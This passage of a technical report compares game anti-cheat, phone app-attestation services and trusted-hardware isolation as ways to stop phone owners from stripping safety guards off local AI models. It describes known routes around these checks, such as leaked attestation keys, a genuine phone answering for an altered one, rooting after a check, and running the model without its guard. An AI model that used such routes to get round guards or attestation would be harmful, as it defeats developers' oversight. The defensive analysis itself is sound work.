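| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8th | Kernel | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Joint 9th | Ordinary program | 86.2% |
| Battlefield 1 | 11th | Almost no local anti-cheat | 98.0% |

Running anti-cheat in the kernel did not guarantee a good result. Warzone's kernel driver missed every kernel-level attack in the tests. Overwatch 2 ranked above Warzone without a kernel driver, partly because it banned players for lesser offences.

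To compare price with strength, the team calculated the correlation between each game's average cheat price *x* and the strength of its defences *y*:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages across all the games. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. Price and strength had a correlation of 0.948. Strength and the share of time cheats worked had a correlation of −0.765. Popularity was only weakly correlated with price, at −0.101.

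With only 11 games, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the first two results probably aren't chance. They don't prove that better defences caused the higher prices, because a company may also invest more in anti-cheat if its players will pay a lot for cheats. But it's hard to see why cheats for the best-defended games would fail more often if the defences had no effect.

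The price alone understates what a defence costs a cheater. A rough figure for a month of working cheating is

price ÷ share of time the cheat works + chance of a ban × value of the account.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cheat costs $20 a month, works 98% of the time and never leads to a ban. A full month of working cheats then costs about $20. If another cheat costs $100 a month, works half the time and carries a 25% chance of losing an account worth $200 to the user, the total is about $250, made up of $200 for the cheat and $50 for the risk to the account. Downtime may matter less to a buyer who is willing to switch cheats, because every game except Rainbow Six Siege had at least one cheat that stayed available throughout the 37 days.

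All 11 games had cheats. The team estimated that between 30,000 and 174,000 people a month bought cheats from 80 websites, but this figure is uncertain because it applies typical online purchase rates to the sites' traffic. Legal action had limited effect. One seller closed after the games company Blizzard won an $8 million judgement against it, but all the sellers that another company, Bungie, took to court were still in business.

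A similar price for tools that disable local AI guards would be useful evidence, since there is so little research on how long those guards delay an owner. But cheats are sold by subscription partly because game updates keep breaking them, whereas a model with its guards removed is a file that keeps working. Most of the evidence from games also concerns casual owners. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues assumed that cheaters run an ordinary copy of Windows, because sellers can't expect customers to install a modified one, but a skilled owner working alone could do so.

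### Start-up requirements since 2025

The 2024 study noted that anti-cheats did not rely on trusted hardware, because requiring it would limit who could play. The next year, the publishers of two large releases accepted some of that limit. EA's *Secure Boot Information* (2025) announced that Battlefield 6 would require Secure Boot on PCs. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 would require Secure Boot and a TPM.

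Activision also moved the check of these settings to Microsoft's servers. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) explains that someone can alter a local check so that it falsely reports "all clear", much like the forged pass from a phone's adapter test. Since the June 2026 update, players who fail the server check can play only one type of match in each of two Call of Duty games, separately from everyone else. Techopedia describes claims that people could bypass the server check, but Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the weakness. Few mobile games use the equivalent services for phones.

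The publishers report good results. EA's blog post *Battlefield 6* (EA_Leeuw) reports that the company's anti-cheat blocked 2.39 million cheating attempts in about the first month, and that about 98% of matches in the week after launch were unaffected by cheaters. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reports a similar share, nearly 99%, for the test version of Black Ops 7, and says that half of detections took fewer than three matches.

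These figures are hard to check from outside. One persistent person could account for hundreds of blocked attempts, and a company can't directly count the cheaters it fails to notice. PC Gamer's *Activision claims 97% of cheaters it catches in Call of Duty* reports that 97% of the cheaters Activision caught were banned within 30 minutes, which leaves out those it didn't catch. Even if EA's 98% is right, someone who plays 50 matches has about a 64% chance of meeting at least one cheater, assuming cheaters are spread evenly.

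EA's open test of Battlefield 6 before its launch comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, and the share of fair matches rose from 93.1% to nearly 98%. Secure Boot may have helped, but EA was also adjusting its detection and removing tens of thousands of cheaters at the time. In a blog post, EA wrote of Secure Boot, "It can be circumvented, everything can", but added that getting round it leaves signs that EA can detect.

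### The motherboard flaw

A PC's main protection against DMA cards is its input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which controls what memory each connected device can reach. In 2025 researchers at Riot found that some motherboards reported this protection as active when it had not started properly. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) disclosed the flaw on 17 December, four months after the manufacturers were notified. The flaw affected certain boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. A DMA card in one of these PCs could read or change memory before Windows and its defences loaded.

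Taiwan's national response team, TWCERT/CC, rated the Gigabyte version of the flaw medium severity, 6.8 out of 10. Its *GIGABYTE|Motherboard* says an attacker needs physical access to the computer. That makes an attack by a stranger less likely, but a cheater usually has that access. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that the user in this situation is the attacker and will help the attack succeed.

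The firmware itself gave the wrong report, so the owner did not need to forge one. An anti-cheat that relied on it would have treated the PC as protected. Mohamed, a member of Riot's anti-cheat team, describes the company's response on its website. If an account or PC shows suspicious hardware behaviour or unusual statistics, Vanguard can stop the player from starting Valorant until they install the manufacturer's update. Riot was also considering requiring the update for everyone in the game's top ranks.

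### Objections to privileged drivers

A fault in a kernel driver can crash the whole computer, and a security flaw in one can give an attacker very broad control. Sims recalls in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud* how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows PCs. A popular game's anti-cheat driver runs with the same privileges as CrowdStrike's software. Evidence of attacks through anti-cheat drivers is weaker. Tweakers' *Anticheat op kernellevel* reports that critics blamed a widely used driver after someone hacked professional Apex Legends players in 2024, but nobody had shown that the driver was responsible.

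Anti-cheats can both strengthen and weaken a PC's security. In their 2025 talk, Collins and colleagues listed four flawed drivers that criminals had used in attacks, all of which several anti-cheats block. They argued that a PC is unusually well protected while someone is playing Fortnite or Valorant. They also found that Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheat, turns off part of Windows' kernel protection to install its own, which players have to trust is at least as good.

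Privacy is another concern, because a driver with these privileges could read almost anything on the PC. OSnews' *How kernel anti-cheats work* warns that a government could pressure a games company into using its driver to open a back door into millions of computers. The writer's solution is to play on a separate PC with nothing valuable on it. Sims suggests that Microsoft's server check could be less risky because it doesn't need kernel access, but worries about PCs contacting Microsoft each time they start. So far Activision has added the server check without removing its driver.

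The requirements also exclude some honest players. *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* (Homola, 2026) notes that the Steam Machine, a Linux-based games computer that went on sale in June 2026, can't run Battlefield, Valorant or Call of Duty. EA reported that 1.5% of its PC players could not turn on Secure Boot. The figure doesn't count people who couldn't run the game at all or who decided not to buy it. Activision acknowledges that some PCs fail its check because of faulty hardware or firmware, and says it reports these faults to the manufacturers.

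Riot has made some concessions to players who objected to Vanguard running all the time. WindowsForum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026) reports that it can now load only when needed on Windows 11 PCs that pass six security checks. After an update stopped many DMA cards from working, Riot joked online about owners having a "$6k paperweight". Windows Central's *Congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight* (2026) reports that players took this to mean that Vanguard was destroying PCs. Riot replied in May 2026 that it had only used the IOMMU to block the cards and had not damaged any hardware. Some players still thought a game should not interfere with a device they had bought.

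### A chat model without a match

A phone maker that builds a guard into its operating system already has the privileges that anti-cheat companies must install a driver to get. Apple's guardrails have this advantage over a guard inside an ordinary app.

Game companies also benefit from watching players over time. Activision's models examine how players aim and move across a whole match, and flag patterns such as repeated kills in parts of the map where players rarely fight. Even a weak test can become useful after many matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test wrongly flags an honest player in 1% of matches and flags a cheater in only 20%. If the company acts after at least five flags in 50 matches, the chance that it acts against a player is

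1 − Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>4</sup> C(50, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>50−*k*</sup>,

where *p* is the chance of a flag in one match and C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* matches out of 50. This gives about 98% for a cheater and about 1 in 7,000 for an honest player. The calculation assumes that the flags are independent, although an exceptionally good player might trigger the test repeatedly. Nobody outside the phone has a comparable record of someone's conversations with an offline model, and keeping such a record would remove much of the privacy that makes local models attractive.

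Other players also help catch cheaters, because they can see that something is wrong. EA received more than 100,000 reports of possible cheaters in the first two days of its Battlefield 6 test. But someone who receives a threatening letter usually can't tell whether a chat model wrote it, let alone which phone it came from.

A company that catches a cheater can ban them from a game they want to keep playing. Activision says a permanent ban for cheating in the Black Ops 7 test version applies to every Call of Duty game. Some companies also ban the PC by recording serial numbers from its parts, and Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, suggests that the chip could make those bans harder to evade. Temporary bans may also work. Activision reports that nearly two-thirds of the players it suspended for using devices that alter their controls later played without them, although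 it can only count the use it detects. By contrast, closing someone's account would not stop an offline model already on their phone.

A ban is also less useful against harmful answers than against cheating, because it comes after the offense. A game company that bans a cheater after three matches still protects the players the cheater would have met in the fourth. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one answer, and a later ban would not take it back.

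## How app-integrity services prove a device's state to a server

Google and Apple offer phone app developers services based on the same idea as Activision's server check for PCs. An app's server receives an attestation that it is communicating with the developer's own app on a genuine phone, then determines what access to grant.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a writing app answers easy questions with a model on the phone and sends hard ones to a larger model on the developer's server. The developer wants the server to answer only phones that run the original app, with its safety checks intact.

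The server first sends the phone a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The phone's protected hardware then creates a private key, which stays in the hardware and makes signatures, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures. The hardware also produces a certificate, a signed document that contains the public key, the challenge, and facts about the app and the phone's start-up.

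The hardware signs this certificate with an attestation key that was already in the phone. That key has its own signed certificate, and the chain continues up to a root certificate from Google, which the server already holds. If every signature in the chain is correct, the phone's owner can't simply have written the certificate themselves.

The server compares the challenge in the certificate with the one it sent, so an old certificate won't work. It also checks each certificate against a revocation list, where Google publishes the keys it no longer trusts. Finally, it uses the certificate to check whether the phone started a verified operating system and runs the right app. If so, the server answers the hard question. If not, it can refuse or ask the user to log in again.

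The server has to do this checking itself. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers, "Don't complete the following validation process on the same device." *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) notes that some developers made a similar mistake with SafetyNet, Google's previous service, which let people bypass their checks.

### Android key attestation

On Android, a developer's server can do all of this checking directly. According to the GrapheneOS project, which develops a security-focused operating system based on Android, the certificate identifies the app, its version and the key used to sign it. The certificate also gives the state of verified boot, the key used to sign the operating system, and how recent the system's security updates are.

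According to Google, a valid chain proves that the new key is in hardware Google believes to be secure and that the key has the properties listed in the certificate. A server that checks chains carelessly can still accept one that proves neither. Phones that launched before Android 7 can produce a similar-looking certificate signed with a key from Android's public source code, so anyone could have signed it. Someone can also add certificates with invented facts to the end of a genuine chain. If more than one certificate lists such facts about the key, the server therefore has to use the one closest to the root.

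This work may be one reason few developers use key attestation directly. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large study of how Android apps store keys, found that apps requested attestation for only 0.98% of the keys they generated.

### Google's Play Integrity verdicts

With Play Integrity, Google does most of the checking and sends the developer's server a set of verdicts. One verdict covers whether the app matches a version that Google Play recognises, and another covers whether the user got it from Google Play. Verdicts on the device have three levels. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the definitions that have applied to those devices since May 2025.

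| Device verdict | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device with key attestation | The owner may have root access, or the device may be answering for another |
| Device | A certified device with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's certified system | The system may be years out of date |
| Strong | Everything in the device verdict, plus security updates from the last year | The system may lack the latest fixes |

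A locked bootloader starts only an operating system whose signature the phone can verify. On many Android phones, the owner can unlock the bootloader and install another system, but unlocking erases the user's data from the phone.

Requiring the strong verdict also turns away honest owners. Google estimated that the rule about recent updates would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%, and many of the affected owners might have no way to get newer updates. Google therefore suggests different responses to different verdicts, such as an extra log-in step for a less trusted device.

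### Apple's App Attest

App Attest begins with a new key in the Secure Enclave, Apple's protected hardware. The phone sends data about itself to Apple, whose server examines the data and returns an attestation for the new key. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* explains how the developer's server then ties this attestation to the challenge. It calculates

*n* = H(*A* ‖ H(*c*)),

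where *c* is the challenge, *A* is data that identifies the app and its key, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The same *n* has to appear in the certificate. If someone reuses an old attestation with a new challenge, or changes the app's identity in *A*, the two values won't match.

After this, the phone doesn't need to contact Apple for each request. It signs requests with the attested key, and each signature, which Apple calls an assertion, includes a counter that goes up every time. If the last request was numbered 41, the server should reject another one numbered 41 or lower, because it may be a copy of an earlier request.

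Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes additions in iOS 27 that let the server check which version of the app is running and whether it came from the App Store or another source, such as Apple's service for test versions. App Attest also became available on Macs with macOS 27. On Macs, Apple ties the key to two security settings that protect the operating system, so the server can detect if the owner has turned one of them off.

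On iPhones, the evidence about the operating system is weaker. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on human-in-the-loop controls that use a phone, notes that App Attest does not verify whether the operating system is intact. A server has to assume, without being able to check, that nobody has gained root access. Apple's own presentation describes the attestation more broadly, as assurance that the app is running on a secure Apple device.

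### Leaked signing keys

Attestation depends on the secrecy of the keys that sign the certificates. Phone makers traditionally installed these keys in the factory, usually encrypted so that only one phone could use them. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that some makers or their suppliers used unencrypted keys outside controlled testing, although Google forbids this on phones for sale. Anyone who obtained such a key could use it on another device to produce attestations that looked genuine.

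Many phones share each factory key, because a unique key would let every app track the phone. Sharing makes a leak harder to repair. Suppose 100,000 honest phones share a key, and the owners of 50 altered phones are using a leaked copy. Google can either revoke the key, which makes the honest phones fail the check along with the altered ones, or leave it valid and let the altered phones keep passing.

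Google says that it normally revokes leaked keys within several days of discovering them, but that it considers how many phones this would affect and may wait if they can securely receive new keys. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys sold openly often stop working within days or a couple of weeks. Some sellers claim their keys will last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises readers to be sceptical.

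A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys have little effect on most services. A criminal who spreads fake banking apps would need a steady supply of working keys, and deceiving people by email is cheaper. But leaked keys do help people who want their own altered phone to pass a check, and those people matter most to a developer who wants to limit what a phone's owner can do.

Remote key provisioning makes leaks less likely and easier to repair. The factory records only a public key for each phone, and the phone later receives short-lived certificates over the internet. If one phone's key is compromised, Google can revoke that phone without affecting others. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method.

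Google also changed its root certificate in 2026. Phones with remote provisioning began receiving certificates from the new root in February and were due to use only that root by 10 April. Older phones with factory keys can't switch, so servers have to accept both roots, and old leaked keys remain a problem. If a developer forgot to add the new root, the server would reject phones with the better-protected keys and still accept the older ones. A developer could accept only remotely provisioned keys for the most sensitive requests, but many people with older phones would lose access.

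### A genuine phone that answers for another

The owner of an altered phone can pass attestation without a leaked key if a second, unaltered phone can answer the server's challenge. *Symbolic Modelling of Remote Attestation Protocols for Device and App Integrity* (Aldoseri, Chothia and colleagues, 2023) reports this weakness in version 2 of Samsung's attestation system, Knox. Knox's signed report described the phone but not the app that had requested it, so an app on an altered phone could pass the challenge to an unaltered one and present the answer as its own. A program that searches for ways to break a protocol's security rules found the weakness from a description of the system.

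Samsung agreed that the attack worked in theory. The researchers did not demonstrate it on real phones because Samsung provided the necessary software only under a confidentiality agreement. Version 3 includes details of the app, and the researchers confirmed in their analysis that this fixed the weakness.

Identifying the app makes such relaying harder but doesn't prevent it, because a genuine phone can also run the genuine app. Apple warns that a compromised device can "act as a broker" for altered copies of an app on other devices. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations* (Lou), a developer asks how this fits with Apple's promise of a secure device. An Apple engineer replies that someone could set up one device purely to generate attestations and pass them to the others. The private key can't leave that device, so the device also has to sign each later request.

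Apple gives developers a fraud metric to help them find these devices, an approximate count of the keys that one device has attested for an app over the past 30 days. A phone that supplies separate keys to 500 altered copies should have a count of about 500. Each reinstallation also requires a new key, so a legitimate user's phone should have a count of about four if the user has reinstalled the app three times.

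However, someone who uses one genuine phone to answer for one altered phone adds only one key, which would look the same as a single reinstallation. The metric is therefore more useful against a business that sells access to many people than against a skilled owner with two phones. Apple tells developers to investigate sudden increases in this number rather than block people because of the number alone.

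### Changes after the check

According to Aldoseri and colleagues, an attestation guarantees only that the phone was in a trustworthy state at some point between the server's request and its check of the answer. Suppose a phone passes the check at 9:00, the server sends it a new model at 9:01, and the owner uses a flaw in the operating system to gain root access at 9:30. The attestation was accurate, but the owner can now read the model and change the app.

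The gap can be much longer if a server doesn't use a challenge, because an app can then send a certificate from months earlier, when the phone was still unaltered. The same researchers found that Google's published instructions for key attestation had left out the challenge. They reported the problem in November 2021, and Google accepted the report and said it had corrected the instructions.

Developers using Play Integrity can choose between two kinds of request. A classic request makes a fresh assessment each time, which takes longer. A standard request reuses some information stored on the phone, so it is fast enough for frequent checks but may rely on older evidence. MacDonald and Herwig describe this as a trade-off between speed and the length of the gap. Neither covers what happens after the server replies.

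A flaw in the operating system can also defeat the check. Verified boot records which system the phone started, and that record doesn't change if someone takes control of the system later. The altered system can then change what an unmodified app reads from memory. All the attestation systems that Aldoseri and colleagues studied rely on nobody being able to gain root access while the phone is running, which the researchers call a strong assumption that may not always hold.

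The hardware also signs the date of the phone's latest security update, and GrapheneOS explains that someone who gains root access after start-up can't easily change it. A server can therefore refuse phones that lack the fix for a known flaw. The strong verdict is only a rough check, since a phone last updated eleven months ago still passes. Checking the date doesn't help against a flaw that the system's maker hasn't discovered.

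Aldoseri and colleagues also assume that nobody can extract keys from the protected hardware, although this may be possible with a physical attack. Extracting the keys would remove all the protection that attestation offers.

### Tests on one phone

There is some direct evidence that hardware-backed checks are harder to fool than checks inside an app. Ruscigno (2026) built an app to test three kinds of check on a Google Pixel 8a running Android 16, and ran it in seven scenarios that used increasingly thorough ways to hide root access. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published the study, *Can Root Detection Be Trusted?*, in March.

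The simplest check looked for files usually found on a phone with root access. It failed in two of the seven scenarios, once because the rooting software had a different name and once because other software hid the files from the app. A second check looked for signs of tampering in the app's memory and detected root access in all seven.

The third check was Play Integrity. Neither of the two tools meant to make the phone look like a certified device obtained the device verdict. The basic verdict stayed the same throughout, as expected, because Google allows phones with root access to receive it. The basic verdict therefore does not prove that a phone is unaltered.

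The study covers one phone, one test app and two spoofing tools. Both tools imitated a certified device's identifying details, so their failure is weak evidence about attacks that use leaked keys or a second phone to answer the challenge. The memory check succeeded, but the methods in the test were probably not designed to defeat it, and a skilled owner who knew about it could try to remove it from the app. The hardware-backed verdict doesn't have this weakness if a server acts on it. *Can Root Detection Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that Ruscigno built all three checks within hours using AI coding tools, so adding them need not take much work.

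### How many apps use these services

MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps for text that appears in programs using Play Integrity or SafetyNet. They collected the apps in April 2025, about three months after Google shut SafetyNet down. About 90% of the apps contained none of this text.

| Type of app | Apps examined | Neither service | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 86.7% | 9.3% |
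| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 2.0% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 2.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 1.2% |

The last column includes apps that referred to both services. Most of the remaining banking, cryptocurrency and government apps referred only to SafetyNet, which no longer worked. Either those apps did not need the result for anything important, or their developers had set them to continue without it.

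Many apps that contain Play Integrity may not use it to protect themselves. The researchers took apart 7,334 apps and found the service's code in 7,323 of them. In 2,393 of these, the code appeared only in components from other companies, such as tools for logging in or blocking automated traffic. These components often protect their makers' servers, which helps the app only if it depends on those servers for something important.

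A text search can't show whether an app ever runs the code or what a server does with the verdict. The low figures also don't always mean bad security, since an app without a server has little use for attestation. This explanation applies less to banking apps, which normally depend on a server.

Google's October 2025 blog post *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* says that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. But developers choose whether to use these features, and those who do may also take more care in other ways. MacDonald and Herwig found this pattern in banking apps, where 86.0% of those that used Play Integrity also tried to detect root access, compared with 51.6% of the rest. The 80% figure therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from Play Integrity itself. A better test would introduce the service for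 a random half of an app's users and compare the two groups.

### The dispute over alternative systems

GrapheneOS strongly objects to Play Integrity. It uses verified boot with a locked bootloader and doesn't require root access, but it can't obtain the device verdict because Google hasn't certified it. Clubic's *Google et Apple vont décider qui accède à internet* explains that certification requires a phone to include Google Mobile Services, a package of Google's apps and services that GrapheneOS doesn't distribute. The project complains that phones without a security update for ten years can still pass. It argues in Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* that the real purpose is to exclude hardware and software that Google and Apple haven't approved.

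Google gives a different reason for relying on certification. It says a certified device runs predictable software, has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security model, and came with Google's malware protection. Google also points out that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone, because each developer decides how to respond to a verdict. But a developer who requires the device verdict will exclude GrapheneOS, whether or not they meant to.

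The project's narrower complaint is consistent with Google's definitions. Only the strong verdict requires recent updates, so a badly outdated phone can pass the device verdict while one running a current version of GrapheneOS fails. The device verdict is mainly evidence that a phone has an approved system, and developers shouldn't treat it as a measure of that system's security. The definitions don't show whether Google designed it this way to limit competition.

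Developers can avoid the problem by using key attestation directly. The certificate identifies the key that signed the operating system, so a server can accept Google's certified systems and also keep a list of other keys it trusts. GrapheneOS publishes its keys for this purpose. According to IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche*, the project says that about 12 banking apps now explicitly accept its system, and that about 90% of banking apps work on it anyway. But developers have to update the list for new phones and decide which other systems to include.

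Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* describes another alternative, UnifiedAttestation, in which a group of European companies would check and certify each other's systems. GrapheneOS opposes this too, because phone makers would still decide which systems people can use.

GrapheneOS also recommends pinning, in which a server records a phone's key and later checks that it is communicating with the same phone. A key leaked from another phone can't be used to impersonate the pinned one. Pinning works well for an honest owner who wants to keep strangers out of an account, but it does much less to restrain an owner whose phone was already altered when the server first recorded its key.

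### What a verdict shows about a local model

A developer of a local AI app could use these services to learn whether a phone has the original app and a certified operating system. An owner who repackages the app to remove a built-in guard should no longer receive a good app verdict. But Play Integrity compares the app with the version that Google Play distributed, so the verdict doesn't cover an adapter that the phone trained overnight.

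An app can attach its own data to a request for a verdict. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a system that uses this feature to link a newly created key to the verdict. The writing app from the earlier example could similarly attach its adapter's hash and the result "196 of 200, pass". This would make the result harder to forge, because the owner would have to obtain a good verdict as well as write the message.

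The signature would show only that the genuine app reported 196 refusals from a phone that passed the check. To conclude that the adapter actually refused 196 prompts, the developer would have to assume that nobody had interfered with the app while it ran the test. Even if the report were accurate and the 200 prompts were a random sample, the adapter's refusal rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to 99%, and its behaviour on very different prompts could be much worse.

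A bad verdict also matters only if the server can withhold something. When the writing app sends a hard question to the developer's server, the server can refuse to answer. Google lists "generating AI content" among the moments when an app might request a verdict, and NowSecure (2026) reports that Apple advises developers of cloud model packages to use App Attest. In both cases, attestation can protect a model on a server. But the app answers easy questions with a model already on the phone, which the server cannot withhold. The developer could make the app stop working after a bad verdict, but the owner could remove that instruction like any other local gate.

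A server can also refuse to send the model to the phone. PiunikaWeb (2024) reported that some Pixel 9 owners who had unlocked their bootloaders couldn't download the models for certain AI features. People suspected a check on Google's servers, but the cause was unclear. Android Authority found a clearer restriction in Google's documentation, which states that a summarising feature based on Gemini Nano doesn't support phones with unlocked bootloaders.

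This approach works better on phones that erase their data when the owner unlocks the bootloader, because the owner loses the downloaded model and has to request it again, and the server can then refuse. Aldoseri and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for protecting an app's code, which the server releases only after attestation. They say it stops attackers who can't gain root access without restarting the phone. An attacker who can gain root access without a restart could still copy the model after a successful check and share it.

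Attestation could also help verify records that a phone sends later. *Aegon* (2026) proposes using a key in a phone's protected hardware to sign receipts for AI agents that read web pages on the phone. The phone can create receipts while offline and submit them together when it reconnects. If Google revokes the phone's attestation key, new receipts fail the check but earlier ones remain valid. A local guard could create similar receipts for the prompts it blocks, and a server could refuse further model updates to a phone that stopped sending them. The phone's current model would keep working, however.

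## Running the model and its check inside protected hardware

Attestation can't remove a model that is already on the phone. In a stronger design, the owner never receives usable weights. The developer encrypts the chat model and its guard classifier together, and a server releases the key only to an isolated environment on the phone, where both models run. The owner can copy the encrypted file but can't use it elsewhere, and only answers the classifier approves leave the environment.

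Two research systems from Shanghai Jiao Tong University come close to this design. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, ran a whole language model inside TrustZone, a trusted execution environment built into Arm processors and widely used in phones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, protected the memory differently. Both teams worked on development boards and aimed to prevent theft of models and data. Neither team lists a safety check among its aims, but one could run in the same isolated environment.

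### One question, step by step

The isolated environment first has to obtain the model. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Offline Model Guard, that verifies the environment through attestation, sends it the encrypted model and decrypts the model only inside that environment. The phone can then go into flight mode.

The owner types the question that scored 0.62 in the earlier example. The app runs outside the environment, so it puts the text in memory that both it and the isolated program can reach. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) explains that in one common TrustZone system, the ordinary operating system allocates this shared memory. The isolated program should therefore make a private copy of the question before checking it, so that the guard and the chat model read the same words.

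The chat model writes an answer and the guard scores it, all in protected memory. The score is 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5, so the program puts an apology in the shared memory and deletes the answer. The owner controls the app and perhaps the whole operating system, but the answer never reached either. This works only if the program holds back each answer until the guard has approved it. Chat apps usually show words as the model writes them, which would give the owner much of the answer before the guard had scored it.

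Isolation also protects trained refusals and soft prompts, since the owner can't reach the weights to edit them. It could solve the problem of the forged adapter report too. If the environment tests a personal adapter and then loads the same copy, the owner can't test one file and use another.

The owner can still stop the environment from running. Both Shanghai teams leave such interference out of scope. It does little harm here, because stopping the program also stops the model from answering.

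### What the developer has to trust

| Part | What it has to do | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build sound isolation and keep signing keys secret | A fake environment obtains the weights |
| Firmware | Start only approved isolation software | The owner loads an altered version |
| Isolation software | Keep the ordinary operating system out of protected memory | The owner reads the weights or a blocked answer |
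| Accelerator and its driver | Process the weights without exposing them | The weights leak during a calculation |
| Model program | Check every answer before releasing it | A harmful answer gets out unchecked |
| Key provisioning | Give keys only to genuine, up-to-date environments | An old version with a known flaw receives the weights |
| Input and output path | Carry text between the owner and the environment | Other software reads or changes the conversation |

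The last row matters most when the check protects the phone's owner. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop an attacker from stealing or altering what an ordinary app sends and receives. Malware could therefore read a private question or replace a safe answer with a dangerous one. An owner who alters their own question gains nothing, because the guard and the model both receive the altered version. But some checks depend on other information, such as the user's age or which payment the owner authorised, and an altered app could falsify it.

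The amount of trusted code matters too, since any of it could contain a flaw. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full driver for their board's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component that speeds up AI models, would have added more than 60,000 lines of code to the isolated environment. They wrote a driver of about 1,000 lines instead and left jobs like scheduling to the ordinary driver. A flaw in TrustZone's isolated side could be serious for the whole phone, because that side can also access everything on the ordinary side.

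### The whole model in TrustZone

Phone makers have mostly used TrustZone for small jobs such as managing keys. It can protect only a few regions of memory, typically eight, and each must be a single unbroken block. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model stored at 8 bits per weight needs about 8 gigabytes. Wu and colleagues found that a phone with 16 gigabytes of memory was already using 8.83 gigabytes just after it started, so permanently reserving enough for the model would displace something else.

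The phone could instead set the memory aside when the owner asks a question, but it would first have to move other data out. On Wu and colleagues' board, this took 6.44 seconds for 8 gigabytes, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary request. Keeping the memory afterwards slows other programs. In one test it cut the speed of a database on the same machine by 43%. Releasing the memory made the next answer take much longer.

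In Wang and colleagues' simplest version, starting the model from scratch added 11.6 seconds to the wait for the first word. Preparing the program took 2.3 seconds, clearing memory took up to 4.2, decrypting the weights took 0.9, and reading the file from storage took most of the rest. Processing a 512-token prompt took far longer, 164 seconds, because phones normally assign the NPU to the ordinary side and leave the isolated side with only the main processor. The NPU was 12.5 times faster, which would reduce this to about 13 seconds.

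TZ-LLM lets the isolated side borrow the NPU. It also loads and decrypts later layers while earlier ones are running, which works because a model always uses its weights in the same order. Compared with an unprotected version, the first word arrived 5.2% to 28.3% later on average, depending on the model and test, and the following words came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The unprotected version also loaded its weights during the calculation, so TZ-LLM would be further behind an ordinary app that already had its weights in memory.

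Apple's standard on-device model is about an eighth the size of the Llama model, so clearing memory and reading the file should take roughly an eighth as long. Adding a guard as small as the compressed Llama Guard would increase that time by about half.

### Only some layers inside

Developers can save memory and time by isolating only part of a model. DarkneTZ, one of the systems Huang and colleagues review, uses TrustZone to isolate only the layers that reveal the most about private data. TensorShield isolates smaller groups of weights and ran up to 25 times faster than earlier protected designs, although the measurements used to choose those weights took 23 to 85 minutes.

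Splitting a model also adds computation. ArrowCloak, which disguises the weights it leaves outside the protected hardware, spends about 41% of its running time restoring the correct results inside it. Wang and colleagues add that several disguise-based designs don't work with quantized weights, which phones rely on to save memory. Some designs that isolate only part of the model have also leaked the weights they were meant to protect.

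A split that protects the weights may still be unsuitable for a safety check. If the last layers run outside the protected hardware, the finished answer appears in memory that the owner controls, and nothing inside can withhold it. At a minimum, the last layers, the guard and the gate would have to run inside. The owner could still alter the numbers that pass between the two parts, so the protected part would need a way to verify them, which a few of these systems include.

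The split that needs the least protected hardware would isolate the guard and leave the whole chat model outside. This hides the guard's weights and stops malware from changing its verdicts, which could help a cooperative owner. However, the owner could still run the chat model without the guard, so this split does nothing to restrain an owner who wants an answer the guard would block.

### A protected virtual machine

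A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs software separately from the rest of the device. The hypervisor, a program underneath the operating system, controls which memory each virtual machine can use. Normally the operating system decides which part of the phone's memory each app's addresses refer to. The hypervisor adds a second lookup that the operating system can't change. To protect a block of memory, the hypervisor removes it from the second lookup, so even someone with root access can't reach it through the operating system.

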